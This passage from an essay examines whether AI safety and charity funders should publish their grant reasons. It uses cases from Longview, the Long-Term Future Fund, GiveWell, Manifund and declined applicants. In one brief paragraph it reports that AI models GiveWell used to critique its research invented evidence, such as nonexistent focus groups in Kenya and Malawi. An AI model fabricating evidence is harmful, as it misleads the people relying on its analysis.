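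For *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) started with public material and then used private documents. Longview gave him nearly full access to its case for several of the fund's grants and at least partial access to its reasoning on six others, along with internal questionnaires and an annotated list of its advisors. For the remaining grants, he saw only what Longview had told donors. He noted that these documents generally contained fewer considerations than the staff had weighed internally. Other funders' public reports are likely to leave out considerations too.

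He was surprised to learn from Longview's internal lists and examples how large its network was and how actively it used that network to find projects. But he had seen only one grant that Longview considered thoroughly and then rejected, so he knew little about how it turned projects down. Longview had also removed identifying details from some of the key considerations. He warned readers that they would still have to trust his judgment to a significant extent.

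They also had to trust him despite a conflict of interest. Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022 and asked Longview to manage it, and its staff had written the fund's early grant reports. It gave up that role partway through the evaluation. Both organizations were also projects of Effective Ventures. Townsend disclosed all this near the start of his report, which is more than Coefficient Giving usually does for a grant.

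In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can recommended the Long-Term Future Fund but said that it should improve the "quantity, diversity, and quality of its recorded grant reasoning". Donors could hardly have seen this problem from outside. The fund's managers may have had little in writing to publish for some grants, so publishing more might not have helped as much as donors hoped.

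Giving What We Can found no clear reason to prefer either fund and decided to split the money in its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. Its reviews can go against an organization. In the same round, it decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' charity recommendations. A fund that does badly in such a review could lose donations, so the evaluator has more power over it than a critic on a forum does.

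The approach also saves time. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days, or 80 hours, on each organization. If each of Longview's 2,171 donors had spent one hour reading about its grants, they would have spent 27 times as long in total and seen none of the private documents. For people giving a few hundred dollars, a good evaluation is probably more useful than a longer payout report. But the approach is risky because so many people depend on two researchers who said they had limited expertise in the field.

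Evaluations also go out of date. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* noted that Giving What We Can had last examined both funds in 2023 and that a new look at them was one of its next priorities. In 2026 both funds began closing. Giving What We Can now lists the Transformative AI Fund and Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund as options for donors who want to do their own research, but it doesn't recommend them because it hasn't evaluated them yet. A recommendation is of little use once a fund has closed, but donors can still learn something from its old payout reports about the people and projects it supported.

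Donors can also follow particular people from one fund to another. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund thought that much of their donors' trust was in them personally, and Manifund lets donors support a regrantor of their choice. This is sensible if the person has a good record, but Manifund's appeal for its 2026 program presents a selection of successes. In the main one, four regrantors gave $143,000 in 2023 to Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. By Manifund's calculation, the regrantors' stake had grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the program had spent in total.

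That calculation shows that the regrantors spotted a group before a much larger funder wanted to support it, but not that the research made AI safer. A regrantor who had been right about a project that Coefficient Giving wrongly ignored would get no credit. Donors who choose regrantors by this measure will tend to reward those who are good at predicting what the largest funder will support.

### Open applications and copying

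In April 2026 Brooks promised that all applications, reviews and funding decisions in grantmaking.ai's first round would be public. The terms had changed a little by late June, when applications opened. Applicants could keep certain sensitive details private, and reviewers and funders could leave private comments that other funders could ask to see (Brooks, 2026, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*). Small donors often need an experienced reviewer's frank opinion most, and they now have to ask for access to some of these opinions. Brooks had described the site's main users as people with between $100,000 and more than $10 million to give.

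The round still offers more than most payout reports. People can comment before the reviewers decide, and the organizers set aside $100,000 of the $1 million as grant budgets for the best commenters. Decisions were due by July 28. The terms of Manifund, which distributes the money, require grantees to post public updates every quarter. Over time, these updates could let donors compare what reviewers expected with what happened.

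When people can see one another's opinions, they may copy them. A commenter on Brooks's announcement worried that reviewers would anchor on the first few comments or on names they recognized. Economists call an extreme form of this copying an information cascade. For example, five funders might consider a project that is equally likely to be good or bad, each with a private opinion that is right 70% of the time. The first two like the project and fund it. The third has doubts but reasons that two favorable opinions outweigh one unfavorable one, and funds it too. The fourth and fifth then fund it whatever they privately think.

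A donor who treats the five grants as five independent opinions would conclude that the project is about 99% likely to be good. But only the first two grants carried any information, so the true figure is about 84%. Five sensible funders could mislead a donor in this way.

Some patterns in Manifund's log would fit this story. In February 2026, five regrantors gave Forethought a total of $365,000, in amounts from $5,000 to $200,000. In March, four regrantors gave Transluce $10,000 each. But the regrantors may instead have responded separately to the same appeal, or agreed because the projects were good. The dates and amounts don't show which explanation is right, and the comments help only when regrantors say where their opinions came from, as Becker did.

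The two public alternatives are also not fully independent of each other. All three reviewers for grantmaking.ai's round, Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, are Manifund regrantors, and Manifund's founder advises grantmaking.ai. A project that wins support from both may therefore have been endorsed by the same person each time.

Someone with $500 and no knowledge of AI research will probably do better by copying Nanda than by guessing. Copying is riskier for the field, since projects without a famous supporter may never get a proper look, and a bad project can collect endorsements that nobody has checked.

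As a partial remedy, the commenter on Brooks's announcement suggested collecting reviewers' first opinions in private and then seeing how they changed after a discussion. Brooks had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. Hiding scores at first would take very little effort to try, and reviewers could still publish all their scores and reasons once each had committed to an opinion.

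## Whether outsiders find funders' mistakes

Publishing reasons could also improve later grants, because readers who know more about a subject than the funder could point out errors in the funder's reasoning.

Publishing reasons can fail to correct a mistake in several ways. The published reasons may leave out the mistaken assumption. The few people who could spot the error may never read the page, or may keep quiet because they depend on the same funder. The funder may fail to recognize a good objection, especially from a stranger who thinks about the subject differently, or may never face a similar decision again. Suppose each of four steps has an even chance of succeeding: the mistake appears in the text, a qualified reader sees it, that reader reports it, and the report changes a decision. Publication then corrects one mistake in sixteen, or about 6%. That is below the 13% needed to justify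 spending 20 hours on a rationale for a $30,000 grant, and the chance per grant is lower still because not every grant contains a mistake.

### Karnofsky's experience

By 2017, Karnofsky had been publishing his reasoning for nearly a decade, first at GiveWell and then at Open Philanthropy. In an essay that year, he wrote that he was "hard-pressed to think of cases" in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed the staff's views. The staff had often changed their views, he wrote, but the useful criticism came from a few people who followed the work closely and knew the subjects well. Most of these people also had some relationship with the staff outside public discussion. Comments from everyone else tended to repeat familiar points, seem unreasonable or be hard to understand.

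Karnofsky compared this to academia, where specialists rarely change their minds because of someone unfamiliar with their field. He allowed that the outsiders might sometimes be right and the staff wrong. That makes his testimony hard to interpret, because a funder that can't recognize good criticism from strangers would report the same experience as one that receives none. Still, he had argued for the opposite view for years and had worked hard to test it. He also admitted that he had valued public discussion more when he was an outsider who needed the information, although he thought this was the smaller reason for his change of mind.

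Vipul Naik, who had written about the OpenAI grant, replied that Karnofsky had tested one way of publishing, not openness in general. He compared this to GitHub, where programmers share code. Strangers fix many bugs in some projects and none in others, so someone who has run two projects there can't say much about the value of open code in general. Naik thought more specific writing would attract more responses. He listed four GiveWell and Open Philanthropy posts he found vague, which averaged 4 comments, and four he found specific, which averaged 16. Another commenter objected that flawed or controversial posts also attract comments, and nobody in the exchange measured how useful the comments were. Karnofsky answered that he had meant to describe his own experience, not to make a general claim about transparency.

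Two other commenters thought Karnofsky's way of counting missed some of the benefit of publishing. A stranger might read a public page, become interested, start talking to the staff and eventually become one of the well-informed critics he valued. Their criticism would then count as private, even though they had first become interested through public writing. Karnofsky agreed that this sometimes happened. But he thought it required publishing only enough to interest potentially helpful people, not a full account of every decision.

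I think Karnofsky is right about recruitment, and his point favors publishing reasons selectively. But even well-informed critics can't correct reasons they haven't seen, so the funder would have to show them the unpublished reasons in private.

Readers also said that much of the benefit went to them. One said that Open Philanthropy's work had saved them months of research and that they would often have reached worse conclusions alone. Another argued that as an organization gains expertise, it learns less from its readers while they learn more from it. A funder that asks only whether comments improved its own grants will miss this benefit. However, these readers mostly praised reviews of whole fields and notes from conversations with experts, which a funder can publish without explaining each grant.

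### Paying for criticism at GiveWell

Five years after Karnofsky's essay, GiveWell's *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022) offered prizes for criticism. GiveWell received 49 entries, from health economists and people in unrelated fields, and awarded $99,500 in prizes. It gave another $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, a research group whose earlier critique had inspired the contest.

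A researcher at GiveWell found 100 separate suggestions in the contest entries. One of the two winning entries proposed several changes to the analysis of water chlorination, and GiveWell expected these to shift its estimate for one program by roughly 5 to 10%. The other, by Noah Haber, argued that when a funder ranks programs by rough estimates, some reach the top because errors inflated their estimates, so the funder gives too much to the programs it knows least about. GiveWell had heard this argument before but had never fully dealt with it. GiveWell didn't expect to add or remove any recommended charity because of the contest.

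The critique that inspired the contest probably mattered more. GiveWell had assumed that treating children for parasitic worms raised their later incomes by a constant amount, but the Happier Lives Institute argued that the effect faded. The institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022* puts the resulting loss at 60% of the total economic benefit. GiveWell's best guess was that its cost-effectiveness estimate would fall by 10 to 30%, which would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in funding. If that money could do 20% more good elsewhere, the correction was worth $400,000 to $1.6 million, well above the cost of the prizes.

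So outsiders can find mistakes that matter, at least when they have a detailed model to work through. The contest also showed that unclear or outdated publications waste critics' time. Some entrants suggested changes very similar to what GiveWell was already doing, because they couldn't tell this from its spreadsheets. Others criticized a confusing calculation of malaria deaths that GiveWell had fixed months earlier, but it hadn't yet published the fix.

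Open Philanthropy later held a similar contest for essays that challenged its views on AI. A staff member wrote that the winning entries, taken together, had not changed the judges' views very much.

GiveWell's own staff have since found larger mistakes than the contest did. In 2023 they reviewed the research on its four top charities as a hostile critic would, which is known as red teaming. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that fixing the problems led to about $37 million in grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and prevented about $20 million in others. Most of the difference came from checking disease figures against more than one source. For example, GiveWell directed more than $29 million to malaria programs in Chad after finding that its usual source had significantly underestimated malaria there.

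These are GiveWell's own rough estimates, but they suggest that publishing its analyses had not been enough to get such errors fixed. GiveWell also listed its failure to engage with outside experts as a mistake. Its staff spent 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 in 2023, and GiveWell thinks such contact helped it avoid making about $4 million in grants. This supports Karnofsky's view that the most useful critics are informed people whom the staff talk to.

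### Three cases from the Long-Term Future Fund

AI safety has had no contest on this scale about individual grants, but outsiders have examined some of LTFF's decisions. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at the outcomes of grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He searched briefly online for each grantee and compared what he found with what the fund had hoped for. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

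| Outcome | Grants | Funding | Share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Sempere made some of these judgments by comparing the grants' results with the published rationales. Habryka had written in 2019 that Robert Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views. Sempere found that the nine videos Miles had made since then averaged 107,000, and rated the grant more successful than expected. He found the reasons for some other grants opaque.

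The six grants about which there is very little information make it hard to judge the fund as a whole. Depending on how they turned out, between 41% and 76% of the money went to projects that did at least as well as expected. Sempere was initially inclined to treat missing information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he learned that some grantees had apparently produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

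Some of the fund's managers read a longer, private version of his assessment and found it at least somewhat useful. He didn't report that it changed any decision. Commenters also pointed out that the fund had changed a lot since 2018, so lessons from the old grants might not apply to the new ones.

*Review of Past Grants*, a forum post from 2024, started from only a database entry. In July 2022, LTFF approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no trace of the game. The company had released one other game, in 2020, and had since abandoned it. The reviewer guessed that this earlier game had been the main evidence of the company's ability, but couldn't confirm this from the entry.

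The manager who had evaluated the application replied that the grant looked bad in retrospect and that they probably wouldn't make it again. Money had been unusually plentiful in mid-2022, and most early-stage projects of this kind produce nothing. A colleague said the fund had not tied the payments to progress but would probably try to do so for a similar grant now, although agreeing on the conditions could double the time needed to evaluate an application.

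Donors learned from the review about a failure that the fund had not publicized. But the fund asked grantees for progress reports every six months, so it could have learned on its own that there was no game. The reviewer could not show where the original reasoning had gone wrong, because nobody had published that reasoning. The review may not have changed much at the fund either, since the managers attributed their higher standards mainly to having less money.

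Several people in the discussion wanted regular evaluations of past grants, and the manager who had evaluated this one was also sad that the fund had not published more. One commenter suggested spending 2% of the money on an outside evaluator, which would have been about $180,000 a year at the fund's rate of giving in the year to March 2023.

LTFF published a much fuller argument for a $28,000 grant that its managers recommended in 2019. The money would buy copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky that teaches scientific reasoning, for students at two international mathematics competitions. Habryka thought these students were unusually able and that the book could help them think better about their own lives and humanity's future. He didn't know the applicant, Mikhail Yagudin, and said the weakest part of the argument was how little he knew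 about the team. He recommended the grant anyway, partly because he believed Yagudin was coordinating with the team behind a successful Russian printing of the novel.

One critic calculated that each copy would cost $43 and suggested cheaper books about effective altruism, or a link to a free talk. The critic also doubted that mathematics medalists needed help with reasoning, and thought the grant would put newcomers off the movement. Terzic warned that the grant could hurt the fund's reputation and thought the project belonged in a different fund. Habryka replied that the organizers of the competitions liked this novel and would not hand out the alternatives. He also thought it would be wrong to recruit high-school students to a movement.

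The project was funded despite this criticism. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, a private donor decided to pay instead while the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's recommendations, was still making its decision.

But the published argument seems to have contained a factual error about the team. *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* (Samin, 2025) described a separate effort that had given the novel to 1,500 current and former students. When a reader asked about the 2019 grant, Samin replied that he was on the team behind the Russian printing and that it had not coordinated with Yagudin's project. He had learned of the grant in 2019 but made this public correction almost six years later.

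The critics in 2019 had focused on the choice of book and audience, which anyone could have an opinion about. Very few people could check the claim about the Russian team, although it supported the part of the argument that Habryka trusted least. Publishing the claim let Samin correct it, but didn't ensure he would do so in time.

### Corrections before and after the decision

When Habryka posted his reasons, the Centre for Effective Altruism still had to approve the grants, so a decisive objection in the argument about the novel could have stopped the payment. Most rationales, including GiveWell's, appear only after the decision.

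If an error halves the value of a $100,000 grant, a critic who finds it before the decision can save up to $50,000. Once the grantee has spent the money, the correction helps only if the funder would otherwise have repeated the mistake. If there was a one-in-five chance of that happening with a similar grant, the correction is worth about $10,000.

Late corrections are therefore more useful to GiveWell than to a fund that makes one-off grants to individuals, because GiveWell funds the same few programs every year and can use an improved model each time. Paying in installments would give such a fund a chance to act on late corrections. If LTFF had paid for the video game in four equal parts, a critic who noticed the lack of progress before the second payment could have saved it $75,000.

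Outsiders can also comment while a project is still looking for money, as they can on grantmaking.ai. In a very small-scale example, *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, a couple with $600 to give away wrote about most of the projects they considered, sometimes bluntly. Such comments can improve a decision, but waiting for them delays it.

Funders can also publish a prediction and ask people to challenge it before the result is in. GiveWell did this with a grant for water treatment devices in India, asking whether the devices would serve at least 5.8 million people in the state of Andhra Pradesh by the end of the program's fourth year. One commenter checked the figure against other infrastructure projects in India, and GiveWell thought the comment was well reasoned. A challenge like this comes after the grant is made but can still influence how the funder monitors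 it.

Funders can now also get criticism from AI models before they decide, without publishing anything. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes tests on six areas of its work between May and September 2025. Each test took about 75 minutes of staff time and usually produced about fifteen criticisms, roughly 15% of them useful. One useful criticism was that children enter malnutrition programs when their weight is at its lowest, so some would have gained weight without treatment. The models also invented evidence, including focus groups in Kenya and Malawi. By December, GiveWell had the informal impression that about 30% of the criticisms were relevant, and it expected newer models to do better.

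Publishing reasons also lets outsiders check them with AI. GiveWell invited people to try their own AI tools on its reports and grant pages, and at least one person did. In the discussion of *GiveWell's AI red teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, he said his system had found several things GiveWell had missed. GiveWell replied that it had since built a better system of its own. AI tools could make it much easier to find a qualified reader for each rationale, though someone still has to separate the good criticisms from the bad. An AI model can do little with a grant listing, because the listing contains no argument to check.

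### Why errors are harder to prove in AI safety

When the Happier Lives Institute and GiveWell disagreed about deworming, they could argue about how quickly a measured benefit faded and how this affected the estimate. GiveWell also uses its reviews of past grants to adjust later ones. For example, it found that a grant for vitamin A supplements in Nigeria had been significantly less cost-effective than it had estimated, partly because more children were getting supplements through routine health services.

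An AI safety funder can find out whether a grantee finished a paper or a game, but not how much this reduced the risk of a catastrophe. People discussing the missing video game brought up *Universal Paperclips*, a game about a dangerous AI that attracted more than 450,000 players in its first eleven days. One commenter knew of no lasting effect on anyone's work. The manager who had evaluated the Lone Pine grant knew several people who had discovered ideas about AI safety through the game, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. If informed people disagree this much about a popular game, they would probably have disagreed about whether Lone Pine's game was worth funding even if the company had finished it.

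Results can also take many years. A student who received the Harry Potter novel at 17 in 2019 would be about 24 now and might still be working on a doctorate. In the comments on Samin's post, one former mathematics medalist saw no value in giving the book to potential researchers, while another said that reading it ten years earlier had helped lead them into AI safety.

As with the Helena grant, a risky project's failure is only weak evidence that funding it was a bad decision. Sempere found the fund's success rate disappointing, but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk. The managers could also defend the video game grant by saying their standard had been lower when money was plentiful.

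A false statement of fact or a missed prediction is harder to explain away. Samin could dispute the claim about the Russian printing without deciding whether the books would do any good. Sempere didn't need to know how many viewers became researchers to compare the views on Miles's videos with the earlier figure. A funder that wants outsiders to find its mistakes should publish the facts it relied on and the results it expects within a year or two, even if it can't estimate the grant's effect on AI risk.

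## Harm to grantees and declined applicants

The facts that help outsiders check a grant are often about the person or group that received it. A funder that admits it overrated a project also tells readers that the people running it did worse than expected. Karnofsky's 2014 post on transparency, which Open Philanthropy later put on its blog, lists this problem among the biggest obstacles to publishing. GiveWell's job was to recommend other organizations, so it could hardly be open about its own results without being open about theirs. If that made GiveWell risky to work with, good organizations might stay away.

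Publishing detailed reasons is riskier for declined applicants than for grantees, because a grantee whose weaknesses are made public also has the money and the funder's overall approval.

### GiveWell and the organizations it reviews

GiveWell tried to avoid surprising the organizations it wrote about. It generally sent them examples of what it had written about others, and often tried to agree on a first write-up before going ahead with a grant. Grantees could comment on drafts about them, and some drafts took weeks or months of negotiation. They could also take back private information at any time. A charity under consideration could withdraw, and GiveWell would then publish a page saying only that the charity had declined to participate. Some charities withdrew after reading the draft of their review.

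The right to withdraw protects charities, but it makes the public record less reliable because charities with unfavorable drafts have the most reason to withdraw. A donor who finds the one-line page can't tell whether the charity was hiding poor results or just didn't want to share its budget. GiveWell was also reluctant to publish a write-up that made a grantee highly uncomfortable. It would revise the wording until the text included the important parts of its view and the grantee was less worried that readers would be misled. These revisions probably removed some fair criticism as well as some unfair criticism.

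These procedures didn't prevent every error, and GiveWell includes several on its list of mistakes. In 2009 it wasn't clear enough with grant applicants about its plans to publish their materials. In November 2012 a staff member checked all its published notes of conversations and found two sets that the other party had not yet approved. The month before, GiveWell had accidentally posted a draft of a blog post called "Evaluating people", which discussed individuals and organizations that the final version left out. Staff replaced it within five minutes, but Google kept a copy for several hours. GiveWell apologized to everyone mentioned and sent them what it had written about them. It then began storing private and publishable notes in separate folders and checking its uploads every week.

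GiveWell also regretted the tone of a 2009 post, "Celebrated charities that we don't recommend". The post made GiveWell sound confident that these charities were not doing good work, when it lacked the information to be confident either way. Readers often misread its views in this way, and the charities faced unnecessary hostility as a result. A funder that published its refusals would probably have the same problem, even if it had turned most applicants down only because others looked slightly better.

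### Why individuals have more to lose

Published criticism can do more lasting harm to an individual than to an organization. An organization can replace a weak manager or show a new funder its latest results, but a researcher on a six-month stipend keeps the same name in every later job. In its May 2021 report, the Long-Term Future Fund explained a $60,000 grant to an independent researcher. Its main concern was that the researcher's earlier work in another field had only six citations. The fund manager also gave several reasons for confidence, but a future employer who searches for the researcher's name may remember only the six citations.

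Some published doubts are more serious. In the April 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues, a manager explaining a grant for a two-day workshop mentioned concerns about the integrity and judgment of the recipient organization's chief executive. This is useful to donors, who might not want to support that person, but the remark is still on the fund's website.

Other applicants want privacy for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Bergal mentioned people who sought money for mental health support and did not want that widely known. A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2023 report sympathized with people early in their careers who might not want a public link to effective altruism, especially in exchange for a fairly small grant.

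Leaving out a grantee's name may not conceal their identity. LTFF's 2021 report included a grant to an anonymous doctoral student, but the entry gave the university, the supervisor, the research topic, the years of study and the date of an earlier grant. Colleagues could probably have identified the student. The fund showed its reports to grantees before publishing them, so the student had presumably agreed to the entry. Bergal later acknowledged that the fund's anonymous entries were probably still more detailed than people would like.

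### Optional reports at LTFF

In December 2021, EA Funds announced that applicants to LTFF and its sister funds could choose not to have a public report. Bergal explained that several people had said they weren't applying because they didn't want a report. She hoped LTFF would become a good default source of money for individuals and new organizations, and thought funding more people was worth the loss of transparency.

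EA Funds told individuals and new organizations that opting out of a public report would very rarely affect their chances, and it promised to contact anyone for whom it would make a substantial difference. For an established organization, opting out might slightly reduce the chance of a grant, but it could instead accept a public report and ask EA Funds to leave out individuals' names. If the fund's managers were uncomfortable making a grant privately with the fund's money, they might ask to forward the application to private donors or other large funders.

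The objections became sharper after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder had been one of the largest donors to effective altruism, and FTX had misused its customers' money. One commenter called LTFF a black box and said donors could not tell whether it was giving money to charities run by the managers' friends. Another thought a fund had to account for money it held in trust, but did not think it had to publish its full reasoning.

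The interim head of EA Funds wrote that the funds were mostly for donors who were happy to rely on the managers' judgment. A commenter pointed out that Giving What We Can was recommending such funds to "most people", who had no way to tell whether that judgment was good. This objection is hard to answer, because published reasons are one of the few ways that donors who don't know the managers could assess their judgment.

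EA Funds replied that the vast majority of projects did not opt out and that its trustees oversaw large grants. Linchuan Zhang suggested that people uncomfortable trusting the managers give to established organizations or to projects they knew personally. He also thought that only good auditors with access to information about both donors and grantees could rule out theft. Auditors are better placed than forum readers to establish that money reached a real recipient, but that kind of audit wouldn't show whether the recipient was a manager's friend or whether the grant was a good idea.

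The fund's figures partly support these replies. Of the 327 grants in the April 2023 report, 52 (16%) had no public entry, and these made up 12% of the money. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* that 13 of the next 141 grantees had asked for no public report and another 25 for an anonymous one. These 38 were 27% of the grantees and received about a quarter of the money. Most grantees therefore accepted full publicity, but exceptions were not rare.

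The reply about trustees is weaker, because the 52 unreported grants averaged about $27,000 and a check on large grants may have missed most of them. A commenter pointed out that the fund's parent charity also listed its grantees in its annual accounts, but only organizations that had received at least £25,000. Another commenter expected almost all the private grants to be to individuals, whom the accounts left out.

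The interim head had also said that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders so that its donors would not pay for projects they could see little of. But the April 2023 report mentions only two referrals in sixteen months, worth $501,000 in total, and doesn't say whether privacy was the reason. LTFF seems to have paid for most of its private grants itself.

One critic asked for a way to donate only to publicly reported projects. The interim head expected this to have no effect, because other donors' money would cover the private grants. Figures from the April 2023 report support this. Public grants made up about 88% of the money, and until restricted donations exceeded that share, the fund could have made exactly the same grants by assigning the restricted money to the public ones. The option would have given donors no more control, though it might have comforted some of them.

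It's unclear how many good applicants the change attracted. LTFF averaged 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, but plentiful money for much of 2022 and growing interest in AI safety could also explain the rise. Some of the 52 grantees who opted out would surely have applied under the old rule as well.

By 2024 Zhang had become slightly more skeptical of anonymous grants. He thought people had originally wanted them for sensitive personal matters or, less often, for dangerous research. Now, he thought, some grantees plausibly asked for anonymity just because a public funding source could be annoying. He found this understandable for each person but thought it left everyone else less informed. Another manager disagreed. A fund could address Zhang's worry by asking applicants for a private one-line reason, though people with the most sensitive reasons might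 find even that hard to write.

### Totals without names

The day after Bergal explained the change, Devon Fritz suggested a compromise in which the fund would report its spending by category without naming the recipients. It could say, for example, that it had spent $100,000 on individuals' mental health in the last quarter. Fritz doubted that such grants were the best way to improve the long-term future and would be less likely to donate if the fund made them, though other donors might be more likely to. Bergal liked the idea and guessed that most grantees would agree to it, but she wanted them to be free to opt out of even very broad categories.

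The Transformative AI Fund's plan to include private grants in its totals is a version of this compromise. At LTFF, an individual could simply opt out, but EA Funds now says that the Transformative AI Fund will leave a grant out of the database when it and the grantee agree that the work should not be public. This should reduce the number of grants kept private merely for convenience.

Donors can use totals to check whether the fund pays for things they disapprove of, which was Fritz's question, but not whether managers are funding their friends, because totals don't show who received the money. To check that, someone independent would have to look at the private grants and report any problems, as in Giving What We Can's confidential reviews of whole funds.

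Totals can also identify grantees when a fund is small. If a fund makes 25 grants in a quarter and one in ten is private, it has only two or three private grants. A line for "mental health support, $18,000" might describe one person, whom colleagues could recognize. The fund could avoid this by combining several quarters until each category included at least five grants, though donors would get the information later.

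Zhang gave a fuller account of a $17,000 anonymous grant to a biosecurity researcher. He described the general subject, the two outside experts he had consulted, his reasons for thinking well of the applicant and his worry that he had relied too much on the experts. He left out the name and some details, with the grantee's agreement. A donor can learn more about Zhang's judgment from this entry than from many of the fund's entries that name the grantee.

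### What public refusals would do

Reasons for refusal are especially likely to be personal. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, Zhang (2022, posting on the EA Forum as Linch) reported that when grantmakers seriously considered a project and rejected it, they usually doubted that the applicant was a good fit for it. A public list of reasons for refusal would therefore largely be a list of named people whom a funder had found unsuitable.

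A year later, Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), argued in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that publishing reasons for refusal was often unwise, impractical or plainly unethical. The reasons might include things people had told the fund in confidence. Writing them up would take time and could look like an attack on someone with less power. Other funders might treat a highly subjective opinion as settled, and promising people might not apply if they expected public criticism.

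One of Zhang's examples shows how unfair a published refusal could be. He had noticed some mildly worrying signs in an applicant's history and started to investigate, but another grantmaker funded the applicant first. He later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. If LTFF had refused the application and published his worries, the applicant might not have got the money and would have had little chance to prove him wrong.

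Keeping rejections and the reasons for them private can also lead to bad grants. Several donors told another LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident LTFF would fund it and they could do so faster. In several of these cases, LTFF had already rejected the project. Some of the rejected applicants in Zhang's examples had more serious problems, such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data, and a funder who didn't know this might support them.

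When several funders can each approve a project alone, they face the unilateralist's curse, in which the one with the most favorable opinion decides what happens. Suppose ten funders consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the other nine copy the first funder's decision, the chance is 10%.

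Copying also makes a good project less likely to be funded if its value is hard to recognize. If ten funders judge such a project independently, and each has a 30% chance of seeing its value, it has about a 97% chance of support from at least one. If the other nine copy the first, that chance is 30%. Public refusals would stop some good projects as well as some bad ones.

Which effect matters more depends on how bad the worst projects are. Austin Chen of Manifund compared this kind of funding to investing in start-ups, where missing the one great success costs more than backing many failures. Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor in a bad start-up can lose only the investment, while a badly chosen project in this field could do much more damage. Chen answered by imagining a hundred projects. If one did 1,000 units of good, four did 100 units of harm each and the rest did almost nothing, funding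 them all would do a net 600 units of good. If instead two did 1,000 units of good each and three did 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all would do a net 1,000 units of harm. Chen thought the first case was closer to the truth, so he worried less about bad grants than about missing the best ones.

### The letters Green-Lowe published

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe complained mainly about how little funders tell the applicants themselves. The letters he published after funders declined to support the Center for AI Policy varied considerably.

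Open Philanthropy sent the most informative letter. It praised the group's thinking on policy and its progress in reaching policymakers, but said the grant did not meet its especially high standard for lobbying organizations, to which donors cannot make tax-deductible gifts. It still had doubts about the group's "political aptitudes" and thought the group's lobbying record was better than it had first believed but not strong enough. Longview wrote that the group was doing good work but that its donors could not fund every promising opportunity in AI policy. LTFF sent a standard refusal and said it had too many applications to give feedback.

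Green-Lowe objected that Open Philanthropy gave no scores or benchmarks and did not say what political aptitude was or how it had measured it. He wrote that if he had been given clear expectations in 2023, he might have changed the group's work or turned down the money, which could have saved the field $2 million. This is plausible, but he may be overstating what a letter could have done. Open Philanthropy did tell him that the group seemed less suited to lobbying than to developing policy and educating policymakers, which an ordinary nonprofit could do. A numerical score might have made this judgment easier to compare with others without making it more accurate.

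Feedback also gives applicants a chance to correct the funder. One LTFF manager told Green-Lowe he worried that the group confused ordinary failures of AI systems with the danger of human extinction. Green-Lowe replied with three recent articles in which the group wrote openly about extinction. The manager did not respond to them directly, so Green-Lowe couldn't tell whether they had made any difference. An applicant who received only LTFF's standard letter would not have known about the manager's concern.

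The group was also better off because Green-Lowe, rather than the funders, published the letters. If Open Philanthropy had announced its doubts while the group was still lobbying, congressional staff could have read that a major funder questioned the group's political skill. Green-Lowe could wait until the group had suspended its work and had much less to lose. He also showed five large funders his essay a week before he posted it, so they could correct factual errors, and he left the grantmakers' names out of the main text. GiveWell had resolved to give charities similar notice before it criticized them.

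### A confidential register

Funders can warn one another about applicants without telling the public. By August 2023, LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been discussing applicants with each other fairly regularly for about a year, though data protection made this hard for most applications. Zhang was working on a wider arrangement. Chen thought checking with other funders was worthwhile for grants above about $50,000 but too slow for small ones, and Manifund had done it for only two of its first twenty or so grants.

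In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, a 2023 exchange, Kat Woods encouraged declined applicants to keep trying other funders because evaluation was noisy and even the best funders made mistakes. Her organization, Nonlinear, was setting up a network of more than fifty funders. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy responded that a substantial fraction of rejected applications in this area, though far from all, seemed likely to do harm. Woods replied that she would probably give the funders channels for discussing applicants. A commenter objected that criticism is often very personal and that an applicant might well find out about a written evaluation if so many funders read it.

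Another commenter proposed that a trusted third party keep a confidential register of every proposal that any member funder had rejected. A cautious funder considering an application could ask about it, and the third party would put that funder in touch with those who had rejected it. The register would not need to include reasons, and funders who didn't want warnings would not receive them. However, the funders most likely to support a harmful project are also the least likely to ask.

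A refusal alone is also very weak evidence that a project is harmful. LTFF approved 19% of the applications it received in the eleven months to March 2024. Suppose that a quarter of all applications were harmful and that the fund refused every one of them. About 31% of refused applications would then be harmful, compared with 25% of all applications. A funder that avoided everything on the register would mostly be avoiding harmless projects, so the register would be useful mainly for the conversations it led to.

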